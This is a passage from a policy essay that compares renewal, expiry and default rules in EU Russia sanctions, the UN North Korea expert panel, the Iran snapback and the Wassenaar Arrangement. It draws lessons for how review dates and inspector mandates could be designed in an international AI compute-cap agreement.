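Renewals have also been easier than new sanctions. In June 2025 officials were preparing in case Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, let the sanctions lapse, but he didn't (DW, *EU leaders agree to extend Russia sanctions for a further six months*, 2025). At that month's summit, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, blocked an eighteenth package of sanctions over a dispute about gas supplies (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *EU renews sanctions against Russia but fails to pass new package*, 2025). In March 2026 all the members renewed the list of sanctioned names, but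 the twentieth package passed only in April, after Hungary lifted its veto (S&P Global, *EU to revisit blocked Russia sanctions, prepare 21st package*, 2026). A government that vetoes a renewal ends all the existing sanctions and takes the blame, whereas vetoing a new package leaves them in place.

Renewing an unchanged compute threshold in an AI agreement would resemble an EU renewal, and the parties would probably manage it. Lowering the threshold is more like passing a new package, so frequent renewals could keep a cap in force for years without updating it.

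Hungary asked for concessions at two successive renewals of EU sanctions on Russia in early 2025. In January it objected to renewing the economic sanctions, then relented in return for a non-binding statement on energy security that called the integrity of energy infrastructure a "matter of EU security" (Euronews, 2025). In March it vetoed the renewal of the sanctions list three times in one week. The people it wanted removed included Russia's sports minister and a sister of the metals magnate Alisher Usmanov (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). The members agreed on a Friday, with the measures due to expire at midnight on Saturday, and those the EU dropped from the list included the businessman Vladimir Rashevsky (Euronews, 2025).

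These concessions were small, since the EU kept its sanctions on more than 2,400 people and companies. But Hungary could seek more every few months, and it valued the chance. Hungary and Slovakia had insisted on the six-month term, according to Meduza's *EU leaders agree to extend sanctions on Russia for a full year* (2026). In June 2026, after Orbán had left office, neither country objected when EU leaders extended the economic sanctions for twelve months. Euromaidan Press' *EU leaders agree to renew Russia sanctions for a full year* (2026) reports that Bulgaria's prime minister was already threatening to block the next package.

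### New holdouts in September 2026

Hungary's change of government didn't make the next renewal easy. The sanctions list was due to expire on 15 September 2026, and Slovakia opposed renewing it for twelve months (Machová 2026, *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko*). France then asked the EU to drop Usmanov, citing national security. The removal was part of a prisoner release with Azerbaijan, according to Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026). Luxembourg also demanded the removal of the banker Mikhail Fridman, who had brought a $16 billion claim against it.

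Neither demand concerned whether the sanctions on the roughly 3,000 other people and companies were working. The members could not agree on the usual six-month renewal, so they extended the list by seven days to gain time (The Straits Times, *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal*, 2026).

Latvia was the last to resist removing the two men. It had already fought off attempts to remove names at the March renewal, according to the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *EU Member States agree to extend sanctions against Russia* (2026). Latvia had the same veto as France, but using it to keep two men on the list would have freed about 3,000 others from sanctions. Latvia borders Russia and had strong reason to avoid that, so it abstained on the last day and let the deal pass. France agreed to open talks with Latvia about joining a French initiative on nuclear deterrence,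 according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *EU renews Russia sanctions* (2026). As with the arms treaties, the government that had more to lose from a lapse gave way.

In return for the two removals, the other members got a three-year renewal, until 22 September 2029. Ireland, which chaired the talks, said that this "enhances the durability and predictability" of the sanctions (The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026)). The EU made one concession and avoided five half-yearly votes at which someone could have asked for another. A holdout in 2029 may be able to demand more, however, since it can threaten a three-year renewal instead of a six-month one. Reviewing the list less often also delays corrections like the one in March 2025, when the EU removed three people who had died.

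An AI agreement that set a different review interval for each part could create the same problem as the EU's two sets of sanctions. If the compute threshold, the chip limit and the list of approved techniques each expired on its own date, a reluctant government would have several deadlines to exploit. Negotiators could keep the separate review dates and avoid most of this problem by having the old rule continue whenever a review ends without agreement.

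### Freezing Russian assets without a renewal date

The EU made that change in December 2025 for its most valuable sanction, the freeze on about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. The freeze had depended on the same unanimous half-yearly vote as the other sanctions. If one country had refused to renew it, Russia could have taken the money back.

According to Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, the EU got around this by using Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets member governments take emergency economic measures by a qualified majority. On 12 December they used it to prohibit transfers of the assets, with no renewal date. The assets will stay frozen until at least 15 countries with 55% of the EU's population vote to release them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets, moving closer to financial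 lifeline for Ukraine*. Hungary and Slovakia, whose vetoes the change was meant to prevent (Cook, 2025, *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets*), can no longer end the freeze on their own.

The governments also set conditions for ending the freeze. Russia must stop its war and pay reparations, and its actions must no longer threaten serious damage to the EU's economy. The European Commission must review the freeze every year, with the first review due by 31 December 2026.

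Other governments disliked the method even when they accepted the result. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly said it should not set a precedent for avoiding unanimity. Orbán called it unlawful. Russia's central bank has asked an EU court to examine it, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). Kreilinger also warned that countries that lost this veto might use their other vetoes more. Hungary held up the twentieth sanctions package a few months later, but this is weak support for the warning because Hungary had often blocked sanctions before.

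The parties to an AI agreement couldn't copy this rescue. EU members had accepted majority voting on economic emergencies long before the dispute, in a different part of their treaties. Two rival powers would have no similar rule, so they would have to choose the default at the start, as with Kyoto's amendment rule.

### The expert panel on North Korea

The UN Security Council is a closer comparison because it has used both defaults for the same problem. Its sanctions on North Korea, which began in 2006, have no expiry date, but the Panel of Experts that investigated violations had a mandate of about a year at a time. The Council renewed the mandate unanimously for fourteen years.

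In 2024 the Security Council failed to renew the mandate of its Panel of Experts on North Korea. The United States circulated a first draft on 26 February, and members held three rounds of negotiations. China and Russia objected to two later drafts. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), China asked for less frequent reporting and more control over the panel's reports, while Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire every year unless the Council renewed them.

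The fifth draft accepted China's longer reporting cycle, made the panel's midterm report confidential and promised a review by April 2025 of whether the sanctions were still appropriate, but it left out the yearly expiry. On 28 March thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel* records the American explanation that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The panel's mandate ended on 30 April.

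Russia's delegate gave a different explanation, arguing that the sanctions had failed in their aims, burdened ordinary North Koreans and included no way to adjust them as conditions changed. The last complaint has some merit, because the sanctions stay in force by default and the United States can veto any attempt to ease them, just as Russia can veto any attempt to tighten them.

When the fifteen Security Council members disagreed over North Korea, the panel's mandate ended because it needed a yearly vote to continue, while the open-ended sanctions stayed in force. The panel's fourteen earlier renewals, all unanimous, had given no warning of this. Russia had little to fear from the panel until it began buying arms from North Korea, which several members said was the real reason for its veto. A long run of routine renewals is reassuring only while governments' interests stay the same.

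Without the panel, the sanctions are harder to enforce. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea and nine other countries formed their own monitoring team. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) calls it a voluntary collective and notes that its steering committee first met in February 2025. The team published its first report that May, thirteen months after the panel closed. The panel had reported twice a year, but Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) counts two reports from the new team in almost two years. Some Council members seem to doubt that the team has the same authority as the panel.

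An AI agreement's inspectors would face the same danger. If the compute cap were permanent but the inspectors needed a new mandate every year, a government whose leading company had just failed an inspection could refuse to renew the mandate. It would remain a party to the cap and could break it with much less risk of discovery. Negotiators could make the inspectors' mandate last as long as the limits they check. They could also guard against a government withholding the inspectors' budget, which would have much the same effect as a veto.

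### Sanctions on Iran that returned by default

In the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN lifted its sanctions. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so the drafters included a way to restore the old ones that no veto could stop. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a party to the deal could complain of significant non-performance, and the Council then had thirty days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, even because of a veto, the old sanctions returned.

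Britain, France and Germany complained to the Security Council about Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the resolution failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Much of the difference from Russia's veto on North Korea eighteen months earlier was that the Iran sanctions would return automatically if the Council failed to agree.

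The power to complain was itself due to expire on 18 October 2025. The three governments offered to extend it if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. When the offer failed, they had to use the power or lose it. In this case the deadline did force governments to decide, though they decided to end a compromise.

The arrangement had two weaknesses. First, states could dispute who was entitled to use it. When the United States tried in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, most of the Council denied that it still had the right. Second, a default can restore a rule that some states then refuse to recognize. Russia and China called the return of sanctions legally void, which makes evasion easier for Iran.

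An AI agreement could use the same design for a temporary relaxation. Governments might raise a compute threshold on condition that safety tests went well, with the old threshold returning thirty days after a complaint unless both sides voted to keep the higher one. A government that wanted the looser limit would gain nothing from delay. But a rival could complain for commercial reasons, and the government's companies might not build data centres for a threshold that could be lowered within a month. The agreement would need a test of whether a complaint was justified, or a limit on how often either side could make one.

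### Yearly updates under the Wassenaar Arrangement

Sanctions renewals mostly continue the same measures, so the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is a better guide to yearly changes in technical limits. Its 42 members, including the United States and Russia but not China, coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. It isn't a treaty, but its members update common lists by consensus, normally every December, and each then changes its own national rules. The lists don't expire, so if members disagree, last year's version stands.

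For many years this worked quite well, even for a number much like a compute threshold. The lists control exports of computers above a certain performance, measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of calculations a second, adjusted for the type of machine). Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so a fixed threshold would soon have covered machines that anyone could buy. The members raised the threshold from 8 in the 2013 list to 12.5 in 2014, 16 in 2015 and 29 in 2017. Around forty governments agreed to this more than threefold increase in four years, without ratification.

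All of these changes loosened the controls and let companies in every member country sell more, so no government had much reason to object. Changes to an AI cap would usually need to tighten it.

Tightening controls took longer. In 2013 the members added controls on "intrusion software", the tools that hackers and some police forces use to break into computers. Security researchers protested that the wording could stop them sharing information about software flaws across borders. The members narrowed the wording in 2017, and the United States did not apply its version until March 2022. Yearly meetings let governments correct a badly worded rule within four years, but didn't make them apply it quickly at home.

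After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the consensus rule became a much bigger problem. Russia stayed in the arrangement, so Western members needed its agreement to add controls on technologies they wanted to keep from its army. The meetings continued and produced some changes. But in September 2024 the United States imposed its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and exempted countries that adopted equivalent rules from some licensing requirements. A year later, the European Commission added items to the EU's list that the arrangement had not adopted.

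Like-minded governments could act without Russia because they, not Russia, make most of this equipment. Governments could not do the same if the holdout in an AI agreement were the United States or China. Other countries could restrict supplies of chips and machinery, but they couldn't set a limit for the holdout's own data centres.

### Evidence of fatigue

There is little evidence that frequent renewal tires governments. In the cases above, attention rose when renewal was in doubt. The EU's September 2026 deal took high-level meetings in Europe and on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. The United States produced five drafts in less than a month to try to save the panel on North Korea.

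Some apparent signs of neglect are the result of disputes. In August 2026 the Security Council's committee on North Korea sanctions still had no chair for the year, and in 2025 it had no chair until May. Security Council Report attributes the 2026 vacancy to members' failure to agree on who should chair which committee.

The EU's sanctions list grew from more than 2,400 names in March 2025 to about 3,000 by September 2026, and officials had to reassess them every six months. A three-year term will save them a great deal of work, but Ireland defended it as a way to make the sanctions more durable, and reports on the change emphasised vetoes rather than fatigue. Governments may be reluctant to admit fatigue, so their silence doesn't rule it out.

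Missed reporting deadlines are the best direct evidence of fatigue, though they concern reporting duties, not renewals. In 2012 Navi Pillay, then the UN's human rights chief, found that countries had submitted on time only 16% of the reports due under human rights treaties in 2010 and 2011. Counting reports up to a year late, the figure was about a third. Overload is a likely cause, since a typical government reports under several of these treaties, but so is reluctance to invite criticism, and the figures don't show how much each contributes. Participation in the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly information exchange has risen over time, which is evidence against fatigue.

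Governments might also renew on time but stop reading what they renew, and none of these figures would show that kind of fatigue. In an AI agreement, a technical body could check for it by recording how many experts each government sends to a review, how senior they are and how long the government takes to answer a proposed change. If one government answers late and has a demand, it is probably holding out. If every government's answers get slower and none has a demand, the parties are probably meeting too often.
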